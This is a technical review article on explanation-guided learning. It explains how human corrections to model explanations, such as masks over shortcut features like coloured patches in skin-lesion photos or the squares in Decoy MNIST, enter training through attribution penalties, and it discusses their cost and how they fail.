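# Training on Corrections to a Model's Explanations: Auxiliary Losses, Retraining and How They Fail

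## What it means to correct a model's explanation

Explanation-guided learning (EGL) is a family of methods that train a machine-learning model on both the right answers and human judgements about which parts of an example justify them. People often make these judgements by looking at an explanation of the model's prediction and marking what is wrong with it. Training then uses these corrections through an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises, or through altered training examples. The aim is a model that gets the right answer from evidence that will still be reliable once the model is in use.

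Skin-cancer classifiers are a much-studied example. The public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) holds photographs of skin lesions labelled benign or malignant. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) retrieved about 21,800 of them. Coloured elliptical patches lay beside the lesion in 46% of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the patches to a study of moles in children, in which investigators placed them next to healthy lesions.

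Nauta and colleagues trained a standard image network on these photographs and then pasted coloured patches beside the lesions in 361 malignant test images. The network's sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions it detects, fell from 0.886 to 0.191, so adding a patch changed a correct diagnosis to "benign" for about 70% of these images. When they instead painted artificial skin over the patches in benign images, the share correctly classified as benign fell only from 0.999 to 0.788. This suggests that the network had also learned something about lesions, but gave the patch far too much weight.

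The labels were correct. A benign lesion with a patch next to it is still benign, and better dermatologists would label it the same way. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, point out that feedback on a label can correct a model only where the predicted label is wrong. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, call the remaining problem "right for the wrong reasons" and ask the user to correct the explanation instead. New photographs of malignant lesions with patches would also help, but someone would first have to notice the patches and then find the patients.

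A shortcut is a feature, like the patch, that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance when the layout changed. A test set drawn at random from the same pool as the training set contains the same shortcut, so a rule based on position scores the same as one based on shape. Telling the two rules apart requires a shifted test set, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

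Models can also learn shortcuts from data other than images. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) cite a hospital model that learned that asthma lowers the risk for patients with pneumonia. Patients with asthma did have a lower risk in the records, because they had received better care.

### The added term in the loss

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss function, which measures how bad its predictions are. For classification, the loss on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If the skin classifier assigns "benign" a probability of 0.99 on a benign image with a patch, the loss is about 0.01. Further training can barely lower the loss on that image, whether or not the model relied on the patch.

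EGL adds a second number, the explanation penalty, which grows when the model's explanation departs from the correction:

L = L_prediction + λ L_explanation

The explanation here is usually an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input influenced the prediction. In the skin case, *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) sets the target score for the patch to zero and adds a penalty to the loss for any difference from it, multiplied by a weight λ. Suppose, to continue the invented numbers, that the patch has a score of 0.6 and λ is 1. The loss on the image rises from 0.01 to 0.61, while a network that reaches the same 0.99 with a patch score of zero has a loss of only 0.01. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty and gives ordinary training. If λ is very large, the network can lower its loss by reducing the penalty while neglecting the labels.

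The same form covers corrections that mark the right evidence instead of the wrong evidence. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) write the second term as a comparison between any explanation the model produces and any rationale a person supplies. The formula doesn't test whether that rationale is correct, and Rieger and colleagues warn that wrong or biased corrections will produce a wrong and biased model, just as wrong labels do.

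### What the common explainers compute

An explainer is the procedure that computes an explanation from a model. Four of them recur throughout this literature.

Input gradients are the simplest kind of explanation. The explainer takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input, such as a pixel or a table column. A large value means that a small change to that input would shift the output. Ross and colleagues concede that the values can be uninformatively small for inputs far from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

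Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of coarse maps, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each map in a late layer by how strongly the chosen class's score rises as the map's values increase, adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values. The result is a heatmap with far less detail than the image.

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral input, such as a black image, to the real one. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by that pixel's total change. The resulting scores add up to the difference in the model's output between the two images.

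LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients. It splits the input into components such as words or image regions, makes many variants with random components removed, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a small linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to variants close to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the attribution.

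*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares gradient and sampling methods for explaining a model. Gradient methods require a differentiable model and continuous inputs. Sampling methods such as LIME work on any model, but they usually need more computation, and their randomness can make the explanation imprecise. Gradient methods have a practical advantage for an explanation penalty, because the penalty makes the explanation part of the loss, which training has to differentiate.

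### The loop

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) is a method in which a person corrects a model's explanations during training. Friedrich and colleagues break it into four steps.

1. Select: choose the examples to show the person. The choice can be random, manual or based on something like the model's uncertainty; all six methods in their own comparison used random selection.
2. Explain: the model predicts a label, an explainer computes the attribution, and the person sees both next to the input.
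3. Obtain: the person fixes the label if it is wrong and marks what is wrong in the explanation. Software converts the marking into a form that training can use, typically a mask, which is a grid of zeros and ones laid over the input.
4. Revise: the corrected examples join the training set and the model is fitted again, with an explanation penalty or with altered data.

The loop repeats until the budget for questions runs out or the model is good enough. Much EGL research is done without a live person and applies a complete set of masks in a single training run. This is cheaper and easier to repeat, but it leaves open where the masks would come from in practice.

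### Decoy MNIST

Testing any of this requires a dataset with a known shortcut. Ross and colleagues built one, Decoy MNIST, that became a common benchmark. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Ross and colleagues added a 4×4 grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so a 0 has a white square (255), a 1 has a slightly darker one (230), and a 9 has a nearly black one (30). In the test images, the shade is random. A network can therefore learn to classify the training images from the square alone, but that rule is useless on the test images.

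A small network with two hidden layers scored 98% in training and 96% at test on plain MNIST. On Decoy MNIST it scored 99.6% in training and 55% at test. Because the training score can rise when a model learns a shortcut, shortcuts are hard to spot from that score alone. Guessing would give about 10%, so this network, like the skin classifier, still used some of the real evidence.

How much the squares reduce test accuracy depends on the set-up. Friedrich and colleagues report 78.9% test accuracy for their uncorrected model on Decoy MNIST, against 98.8% without the squares. A method that reaches 97% gains 18 points over that baseline but 42 over a baseline of about 55%, so comparing gains across papers means little.

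Decoy MNIST is also an easy case. The experimenter knows exactly where the square is, so a perfect mask takes no effort to make, and the square sits apart from the digit. In their own benchmark, Dembinsky and colleagues added a harder kind of shortcut, a colour cast over the whole image that varies with the class. No region of such an image contains only the shortcut, so there is no obvious place to draw the mask.

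### Where the idea came from

People were giving classifiers reasons for labels before deep learning became dominant. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had an annotator highlight the phrases in film reviews that justified calling a review positive or negative. They then made contrast examples, each by deleting one highlighted phrase from a review. They trained a support vector machine, which here scores a review by adding up word weights, with the added constraint that the original review must score higher than its contrast example by at least a set margin. Since the two differ only in the deleted phrase, the classifier can meet this constraint only by putting weight on the words in that phrase. Accuracy on held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. This was more instruction than correction, because the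 annotator never saw an explanation of the classifier's predictions.

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes explanatory debugging, in which a system shows its reasons and the user edits them. The prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages about hockey and baseball, displayed the words behind each decision, and let users add words, remove them or drag a bar to change their importance. In an experiment with 77 participants, 40 used this version and 37 used one that accepted only labels. After half an hour, the first group scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked, and their classifiers had a higher F1 score (0.85 against 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1). Corrections improved the classifiers more per action, but enough labels could make up the difference. When the researchers refitted the classifiers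 with every word available as evidence, the labels-only group, which had labelled almost four times as many messages, scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87.

EluciDebug could take corrections directly because its classifier, naive Bayes, keeps a separate adjustable number for each word and topic. A deep network has no single number to adjust for "the patch". In 2017, Ross and colleagues instead penalised input gradients wherever a mask marks the input as irrelevant, leaving training to find parameters that keep those gradients small. Teso and Kersting's later method, CAIPI, takes corrections interactively during learning and works with any type of model. It turns each correction into counterexamples, which are copies of the training example with the irrelevant part changed and the label kept.

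### The premise, and three things to keep apart

An explanation penalty acts on a model's explanation, but the goal is to change the model's behaviour. Ross and colleagues reason that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, forcing them to match expert knowledge should bring the behaviour closer to that knowledge as well. Rieger and colleagues state the same condition in the phrase "assuming a truthful explanation method".

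An explainer may describe a network well before it is trained with a penalty on its explanations and badly afterwards, because training can make any change to the parameters that lowers the loss. Imagine a skin classifier that calls a lesion benign because the image contains a coloured patch. If its output jumps when the patch is removed but does not react to small changes in the patch's colour, its input gradient on the patch is close to zero. A penalty on that gradient is then close to zero too, even though the classifier still relies on the patch.

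Three properties therefore need separate names. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what a person marked as the right evidence. Fidelity is how well the explanation reflects what the prediction depends on. Reliance is how much the predictions depend on a given feature, which researchers measure by changing or isolating that feature, without using an explainer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from fidelity, which they call faithfulness, and warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because people will believe it.

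A successful correction has to change the model's reliance on the shortcut. The original skin classifier relies heavily on the patch and its heatmap highlights the patch, so the explanation has good fidelity but low plausibility. If a correction moves the heatmap to the lesion but pasting in a patch still flips the diagnosis, plausibility has risen and fidelity has fallen, while reliance is unchanged.

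Dembinsky and colleagues measure each property differently. For plausibility, they compute the share of the attribution that falls inside the object's mask. For fidelity, they disturb the input features in the order of their scores and check whether the high-scoring ones affect the output earlier and more strongly. For reliance, they show the model the object alone and the shortcut alone, and subtract its accuracy on the shortcut from its accuracy on the object. Fidelity is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody can observe a network's reasons directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the available tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. Reliance is easier to measure when the shortcut is known and removable. Dembinsky and colleagues found that penalties on attributions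 improved plausibility much more dependably than they changed what the models relied on, which casts doubt on the premise behind correcting explanations.

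## Collecting corrections and turning them into training targets

A person's objection to an explanation has to become numbers that a loss function can use. Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases that need different feedback.

- Right for the right reasons: the prediction and the explanation are both correct, and the person does nothing.
- Wrong for the wrong reasons: the prediction is wrong, and the person supplies the right label.
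- Right for the wrong reasons: the prediction is correct but the explanation is not, and the person corrects the explanation.

When the prediction is wrong, Teso and Kersting assume the explanation is wrong too, though they don't ask anyone to correct it. This assumption doesn't always hold for heatmaps, which show only where the evidence lies. A skin classifier can base a wrong diagnosis on the lesion itself, and its heatmap then highlights the right place. In an example from Teso and colleagues, a heatmap highlights a red sports car but doesn't show whether the model responded to the car, the type of car or the colour. Marking the image can't resolve this, so some researchers collect feedback on named concepts instead.

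To correct an explanation in Teso and Kersting's system, the person picks out components, such as words or image regions, that the explanation presents as relevant and that the person considers irrelevant. The correction is a set:

C = {j : |w_j| > 0 and the person believes component j is irrelevant}

Here w_j is the weight that LIME gives to component j. For a text classifier, C is a list of words. For an image, software can turn C into a mask with ones on the marked pixels. This format misses some faults. The explanation has at most k non-zero weights, so a shortcut ranked below k-th place never appears and nobody can mark it. C also cannot record good evidence that the model ignored.

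### Marking the wrong evidence or the right evidence

A mask can mark either the relevant or the irrelevant parts of an input. Friedrich and colleagues argue that wrong evidence is usually easier to identify than the right evidence. For example, someone who doesn't know how dermatologists recognise a melanoma can still see that a coloured patch is not part of the skin.

But ruling out one piece of wrong evidence doesn't lead the model to the right evidence. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised attribution on the patches in the ISIC photographs, the network's heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some images, a possible shortcut that nobody had marked. Rewarding a network for attribution on the lesion doesn't by itself prevent it from using the patch, because it can use both.

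How much a mask of relevant parts rules out depends on what its zeros mean. In a mask of irrelevant parts, a one means "ignore this" and a zero means "no opinion". In a mask of relevant parts, a zero could mean "no opinion" or "irrelevant". Friedrich and colleagues tested one method that rewards the right evidence, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), with this penalty:

L_explanation = (1/N) Σ (heatmap − M)²

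N is the number of training images and M is the mask, with ones on the relevant parts. Heat outside the marked region raises this penalty, so the zeros do count as irrelevant. But the penalty only weakly discourages the network from using a small shortcut. The grey square in Decoy MNIST covers 16 of 784 pixels, so the network can reduce the penalty far more by matching the mask elsewhere.

HINT raised test accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 17.7 points. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, which has the same squares on pictures of clothing, it left accuracy at 58%, while methods that penalised reliance on the square gained 18 to 31 points. Friedrich and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward strategy. But HINT gained 21 points on the same pictures when the mask covered only half of the relevant area, which is hard to reconcile with their explanation. Poor tuning could also explain the failure.

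Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, compared the two kinds of marking using Grad-CAM for both. When the squares were in random corners of the clothing pictures, accuracy was 85.5% with masks marking the square and 85.2% with masks marking the garment. When the squares were in a fixed place for each class, the figures were 86.2% and 84.5%. Marking the square also moved the heatmaps further onto the garment, and Hagos and colleagues conclude that this kind of feedback is more valuable. However, their networks did best with no feedback, reaching 87.7% with random squares and 88.0% with fixed ones. The squares had evidently done little harm, so the experiment is weak evidence about which marking removes a shortcut.

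### From boxes to masks

In a benchmark with artificial squares, the experimenter already has exact masks. Real masks often start as boxes, which are quicker to draw than outlines but less precise. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) used VinDr-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around abnormalities. A box can enclose a lot of normal tissue and still miss part of the abnormality. If the target is 1 everywhere inside the box, as in HINT's penalty, training rewards the network for spreading its evidence over healthy tissue. Faruqui and Dubey therefore require the strongest evidence to stay inside the box but don't require it to fill the box.

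Their later paper, *Learning from the Right Regions* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026), turns the boxes into a penalty in four steps.

1. Merge all the boxes for one abnormality into a single mask, with a one wherever at least one box covers the image.
2. Shrink the mask to the coarse grid of the Grad-CAM heatmap.
3. Rescale the heatmap to run from 0 to 1 and discard values below 0.5.
4. Set the penalty to the share of the remaining heat that lies outside the mask.

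If three quarters of the remaining heat lies inside the mask, the penalty is 0.25.

Merging also applies when several people have marked the same image. If they marked relevant parts, the network may use any area that at least one of them marked, so one carelessly large box loosens the constraint. If they marked irrelevant parts, a single mistaken mark puts an area off limits. Keeping only the areas on which several people agree would make the constraint stricter for relevant parts and looser for irrelevant ones.

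An X-ray can show several abnormalities at once. If one mask contained the boxes for all of them, a network could base a prediction of "enlarged heart" on fluid around the lungs without any penalty. Faruqui and Dubey therefore compute a separate heatmap for each abnormality present and compare it only with the boxes for that abnormality. They average the penalties within each abnormality before averaging across abnormalities, so that common ones don't dominate.

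Faruqui and Dubey tested this on 14 abnormalities and four networks. The share of heat inside the correct boxes rose from 0.05–0.14 to 0.40–0.63. Classification changed much less, with the F1 score over all decisions moving by −0.014 to +0.037. The method helped least where a box was much smaller than one cell of the heatmap's grid. The researchers used Grad-CAM both to train the networks and to measure the improvement, and they acknowledge that better alignment doesn't establish faithfulness. They didn't train a network on one shared mask for comparison, so their case for separate masks is an argument, without a measured benefit to support it.

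### Masks from a vision-language model

Drawing masks takes time, and a model can do some of the work. In *AutoFocus-IL*, Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) trained networks to drive a simulated car and move a robot arm by copying recorded demonstrations. They gave 25 frames from each driving demonstration to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model summarized the task and listed objects that might appear. A separate detector then located those objects in every frame.

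The next step split the recording into stretches in which the same objects stayed in view. For the first frame of each stretch, the vision-language model selected the objects that mattered for the expert's action, such as a pedestrian on the road but not one on the pavement. Software put a blurred spot on each selected object, producing a mask with values between 0 and 1 that marked the relevant parts of the frame. Training penalised the network's internal activations wherever the mask's values were low.

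On unfamiliar routes, the driving score, which combines success, safety and efficiency, rose from 12.2 with plain imitation to 30.2 with this method. The method scored about 2 points higher than the best competitor that used recordings of human gaze, but that gap is smaller than the standard error of the method's own score, so the safer reading is that the automatic masks did about as well as human gaze. With distracting objects in the background, the robot arm lifted a carrot in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 1 of 10 for plain imitation.

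Much of the gain in driving depended on how Gong and colleagues built the masks. The full method keeps fading spots for objects from the previous four frames, which helps when the detector misses something. Without those spots, the score on unfamiliar routes was only 16.0. Because the selection step applies to a whole stretch of frames, the mask may never include a pedestrian who steps off the pavement into the road while the same objects remain in view. The penalty then pushes the network to ignore someone it needs to avoid. Nobody looks at the trained network's explanations before making the masks, so the masks are instructions rather than corrections.

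### Incomplete and meaningless masks

Friedrich and colleagues measured how much mask quality matters by training networks with three kinds of mask. Correct masks covered the whole relevant or irrelevant area, and incomplete masks covered half of it. Arbitrary masks marked a 5×3 rectangle at the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the square and the object. These masks contain no useful information, so they should leave accuracy unchanged.

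They compared six methods. RRR is Ross and colleagues' penalty on input gradients, and RRR-G applies the same idea to Grad-CAM. RBR uses influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would change the model. CDEP, from Rieger and colleagues, penalises a score that separates one region's contribution from that of the rest of the image. HINT rewards the model for using the right evidence, and CE adds counterexamples to the training set. The table gives the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an uncorrected network (78.9% on Decoy MNIST and 58.3% on Decoy Fashion-MNIST) over five runs.

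| Method | MNIST, correct | MNIST, incomplete | MNIST, arbitrary | Fashion, correct | Fashion, incomplete | Fashion, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
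| CE | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

Arbitrary masks raised CDEP's accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 17.8 points, almost as much as correct ones did. Empty masks, which mark nothing, raised it by only 3.5 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5. Penalising some region was apparently enough, almost regardless of which one. Someone who corrects a model with CDEP and sees its accuracy rise therefore can't conclude that the correction was responsible. Random masks have produced similar gains in visual question answering.

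Arbitrary masks had the opposite effect on RBR, cutting its accuracy on the clothing pictures to about 21%, where guessing would give 10%. On Decoy MNIST, the standard deviation of its accuracy over five runs was almost 40 points, which suggests that training broke down completely in only some of the runs. A user would notice this failure but could mistake CDEP's for success.

Incomplete masks worked nearly as well as correct ones for CDEP, and for RRR on Decoy MNIST. Friedrich and colleagues say this holds for all methods, but the table doesn't support that. CE lost most of its gain because half of the square remained in each counterexample, and its shade still revealed the label. RRR-G lost about half of its gain on Decoy MNIST, and RBR lost about half of its gain on the clothing pictures. The tests also leave out a more harmful mistake, in which a person marks the digit or garment itself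 as irrelevant.

In a separate experiment, Friedrich and colleagues supplied correct masks for random subsets of the 60,000 training images. All six methods improved with more masks, but a tiny fraction of the full set was enough. RRR needed a few dozen, while CE needed the most. The conditions were favourable because every image contained the same kind of shortcut and every mask was exact. A dataset with several shortcuts would presumably need masks for each.

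### What people provide, and what it does to their trust

Software generated all the masks in those tests, including the faulty ones. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, studied corrections from 713 people in two online experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs that each contained a face, with a box supposedly showing what had led a classifier to detect the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face. The classifier was fictitious, and in the first experiment the researchers had placed 60% of the boxes correctly.

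Pesenti and colleagues found the quality of the corrections generally satisfactory. They had expected that the order of the examples might matter, because people who see many errors early could become too suspicious and people who see few could become careless. Order had only small and inconsistent effects on correction quality and, within a session, a small effect on how closely participants followed the model's boxes.

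Participants in the first experiment received £1 for 40 images and a questionnaire, or about 2.5 pence per image. At that rate, the few dozen corrections that RRR needed would cost about £1, and masks for all 60,000 images would cost £1,500. Most real corrections would cost more because this task was easy. Almost anyone can find a face, and participants could move the box but not resize it. They also knew what the right evidence was, so they never had to judge whether a feature was a shortcut. Nobody trained a model on their corrections, so the study doesn't show how much the remaining errors would matter.

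Giving corrections may also change how much people trust a model. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, in which people who could correct a model trusted it less and thought it less accurate. The experiments by Pesenti and colleagues can't confirm this, because every participant gave corrections. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since someone who has spent a session fixing errors has good reason to be cautious.

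Seeing explanations without correcting them can raise or lower people's trust in a model. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a simulated model learning to classify tiny images, with the same predictions in every session. Without explanations, 35% believed that the model had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels and fell to 12% when they didn't. The sample is very small, but the fall agrees with the wider literature. Teso and colleagues report that user studies support the idea that explanations help people reject faulty models, with less evidence that they build trust in good ones.

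### Which examples the person sees

People can correct only the explanations they see, and many systems choose which examples to show based on the model's uncertainty. This makes sense for collecting labels, because a label adds little where the model is already confident and right. But a model can also be confident and wrong, or confident for the wrong reason. A skin classifier that relies on patches may be 99% confident about every benign image that contains one, so selecting by uncertainty would skip the images that reveal the shortcut. The person would see sensible explanations for difficult lesions and overestimate the model.

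*Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020) calls this problem narrative bias and proposes letting the person choose the examples. The system shows a global explanation, which summarises the whole classifier with a simpler model, such as a set of rules or clusters. The person looks for a rule or cluster that is clearly wrong and supplies an example on which they expect the classifier to do badly. The system then retrains the classifier and updates the summary. In *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) develop the same approach under the name explanatory guided learning.

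With such a summary, a person could find a rule like "patch present, therefore benign" even if the classifier is never uncertain about patches. But the summary is still a simplification. As Teso and colleagues point out, covering more of a model's behaviour takes more and narrower rules, which makes the summary harder to read. It may therefore omit a fault that affects few examples. The person also has to find or construct a suitable example, which takes more effort than marking one on the screen.

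Choosing examples at random avoids the bias without needing a summary, and it works well for common shortcuts. A reviewer of the benign ISIC images, for instance, would see a patch almost immediately. But if a shortcut appears in one image in a thousand, the reviewer would need to look at about a thousand images on average to find the first case.

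## Penalising input gradients

A mask changes nothing until it enters the loss. The best-known way of doing this is the penalty on input gradients by Ross and colleagues, which many later methods extend or use as a baseline. Their loss has three parts:

L = L_answers + λ₁ L_reasons + λ₂ L_weights

- L_answers = −Σ_n Σ_k y_nk log p_nk
- L_reasons = Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log p_nk)²
- L_weights = Σ_i θ_i²

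The index n runs over the training examples, k over the classes and d over the parts of the input, such as pixels. L_answers is the ordinary prediction loss, in which y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and p_nk is the network's predicted probability for class k. L_weights is weight decay, a standard term that keeps the network's parameters θ_i small and its output smooth. L_reasons is the explanation penalty, and λ₁ is the penalty weight.

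The mask A has a one for each feature marked as irrelevant and a zero for every other feature. Multiplying the input gradients by A removes the gradients of unmarked features from the penalty, so an example without a correction, whose row is all zeros, adds nothing. Each example has its own row because a feature can be irrelevant in one example and important in another. For instance, the same pixel may show a coloured patch in one skin photograph and the lesion in another.

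Squaring the gradient makes its sign irrelevant and means that doubling it quadruples the penalty. The network can still use a marked feature if doing so lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises the penalty. Ross and colleagues preferred this penalty to deleting the marked features because people's masks may be imprecise.

They also considered the opposite, making gradients large in the relevant areas. But a good classifier often has small gradients there. If a lesion is plainly benign, a slight change to it shouldn't alter the diagnosis, so the gradient on the lesion should be close to zero. Nobody knows in advance how large the gradient on a less obvious lesion should be, whereas the target for an irrelevant feature is always zero.

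Input gradients are also fast enough to compute at every training step. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues generated each Decoy MNIST explanation in 0.000045 seconds with input gradients and 1.54 seconds with LIME. At those speeds, explaining 60,000 images once would take about three seconds with gradients and more than a day with LIME.

### A two-class example

L_reasons uses the gradient of the log-probabilities added up over all classes, where the gradient of the predicted probability might seem the obvious choice. A small model shows the difference. Suppose a skin classifier has two inputs, one describing the lesion and one describing the patch, and computes the probability of "benign" as

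p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = v · lesion + w · patch

Suppose someone has marked the patch as irrelevant. The derivative of log p with respect to the patch is (1 − p)w, and the derivative of log(1 − p), where 1 − p is the probability of "malignant", is −pw. Their sum is (1 − 2p)w.

With w = 2 and p = 0.9, the sum is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. The gradient of the probability itself is p(1 − p)w = 0.18, and its square is 0.0324. The table gives both squares for w = 2 at several levels of confidence.

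| p | Gradient of the probability | Gradient of the predicted class's log-probability | Gradient of the summed log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 2.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 3.84 |

When the model is confident, the predicted class's log-probability also has a tiny gradient, so taking logarithms is not enough to keep the penalty large. The large gradients come from the class the model rejects. Ross (2018) points out in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* that the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability. At p = 0.9, the rejected class contributes −0.18/0.1 = −1.8, while the predicted class contributes 0.18/0.9 = 0.2.

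This helps against shortcuts because a network that relies on one is often very confident. For a benign image with a patch and p = 0.99, a penalty on the gradient of the probability would almost disappear, while a penalty on the gradient of the summed log-probabilities is close to its maximum for that value of w.

The summed version has its own weakness. It is zero at p = 0.5 whatever the value of w, even though the probability is most sensitive to the patch there. With more than two classes, it is zero when the network gives every class the same probability. This hardly matters in the small model, because all examples share the same w and the penalty on the confident ones will shrink it. A deep network's gradient can differ from one example to the next, so the weakness could matter more there. Ross and colleagues found the two versions comparable, though summing over classes gave slightly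 more stable results than using the predicted class alone.

The formula also gives two ways to lower the penalty. Training can reduce w, which is the purpose of the correction, or move p towards 0.5, which makes the model less certain without reducing its reliance on the patch relative to the lesion.

### Differentiating twice

Training lowers the penalty using the penalty's derivative with respect to each parameter. Because the penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input, this requires computing second derivatives.

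This can still be done by hand in the small model. Take w = 2 and p = 0.9 again, and let both inputs equal 1. The derivative of the squared penalty with respect to w is 3.71, while that of the prediction loss is −0.1. With λ₁ = 1, a training step therefore lowers w, as intended. But the penalty's derivative with respect to v, the weight on the lesion, is 1.15, which also outweighs the prediction loss's −0.1. The same step therefore lowers v too, because the penalty is smaller when the model is less confident. At a given p, this side effect is proportional to w², so it shrinks as the model relies less on the patch.

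For a deep network, software does the same calculation by double backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation runs the network forwards to get a prediction, then works backwards through the layers to get derivatives. Double backpropagation treats these two passes as a single computation and works backwards through it. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the technique in the early 1990s to penalise the gradient on every input. This penalty can improve generalisation without any mask.

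Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, measures computation by counting linear operations, such as multiplying a layer's input by its weights, which take up most of the computing time. A training step for a network with L layers takes 2L − 1 of these operations without a penalty and 5L − 2 with a penalty on a gradient other than that of the prediction loss, as is the case here. For the three-layer network that Ross and colleagues used, that is 5 operations without the penalty and 13 with it. The ratio approaches 2.5 as networks get deeper.

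Summing the log-probabilities before differentiating keeps the number of operations at this level. Penalising the gradient for each class separately would take 2L − 1 + C(3L − 1) operations for C classes, or 85 for the same network with ten digits. Etmann gives an algorithm that saves up to about a third of these operations for some networks.

In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) report that the derivatives of a penalty on input gradients were 2.5 times slower to compute than those of the prediction loss, and training needs both. They suggest that this extra computation has helped to keep such methods from becoming popular.

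Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid the second differentiation. They compute the input gradient once, move the input a small distance h in that direction, and measure how much the loss changes. The squared change divided by h² approximates the squared size of the gradient. Training treats the direction as fixed, so ordinary backpropagation is enough. This method was roughly 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, training took about 33 hours on four graphics processors, compared with 20 hours without the penalty.

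Finlay and Oberman penalised the gradient across the whole image to make networks resist tiny malicious changes. Their shortcut calculation would work with a mask only if its small step stayed inside the marked region and followed the gradient of the summed log-probabilities.

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The raw output of such a network is made up of linear pieces, and the input gradient is constant within each piece. Etmann shows that this gradient still changes with the parameters, so training can adjust it. In the simplest case, an active unit that multiplies its input by a and then by b has an input gradient of ab, which changes with either parameter. The gradient jumps when a unit switches on or off, but averaging over a batch of examples smooths out much of the effect.

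### What the penalty achieved

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on small networks with two hidden layers, mostly with λ₁ = 1,000 and λ₂ = 0.0001. On Decoy MNIST, where the grey squares had cut test accuracy to 55%, they marked the square in every training image. Test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached when trained on plain MNIST.

Their second dataset, Iris-Cancer, is a table that contains a shortcut. Each of its 100 rows joins four measurements of an iris flower to 30 measurements of a breast tumour. The species of iris always matches the tumour's class, so a network can use either set of measurements. Average test accuracy over 350 random splits was 92%, but it fell to 81% when the researchers removed the iris measurements from the test data. Networks trained with those four columns marked as irrelevant were almost equally accurate with and without them.

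Deleting the four iris columns before training would have been simpler, since they are irrelevant in every row. The experiment tells us more about finding the shortcut than about removing it. Input gradients showed that the network depended on the iris measurements, while LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the tumour data. Someone who saw only LIME's explanation would have had no reason to correct it.

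The third dataset consists of artificial 5×5-pixel images in which each pixel has one of four colours. In one class, the four corner pixels are the same colour and the three top-middle pixels are all different colours. In the other class, neither is true. Either rule is enough to classify the images, but networks trained in the ordinary way always used the corners. When Ross and colleagues penalised the corners, networks used the top-middle pixels instead.

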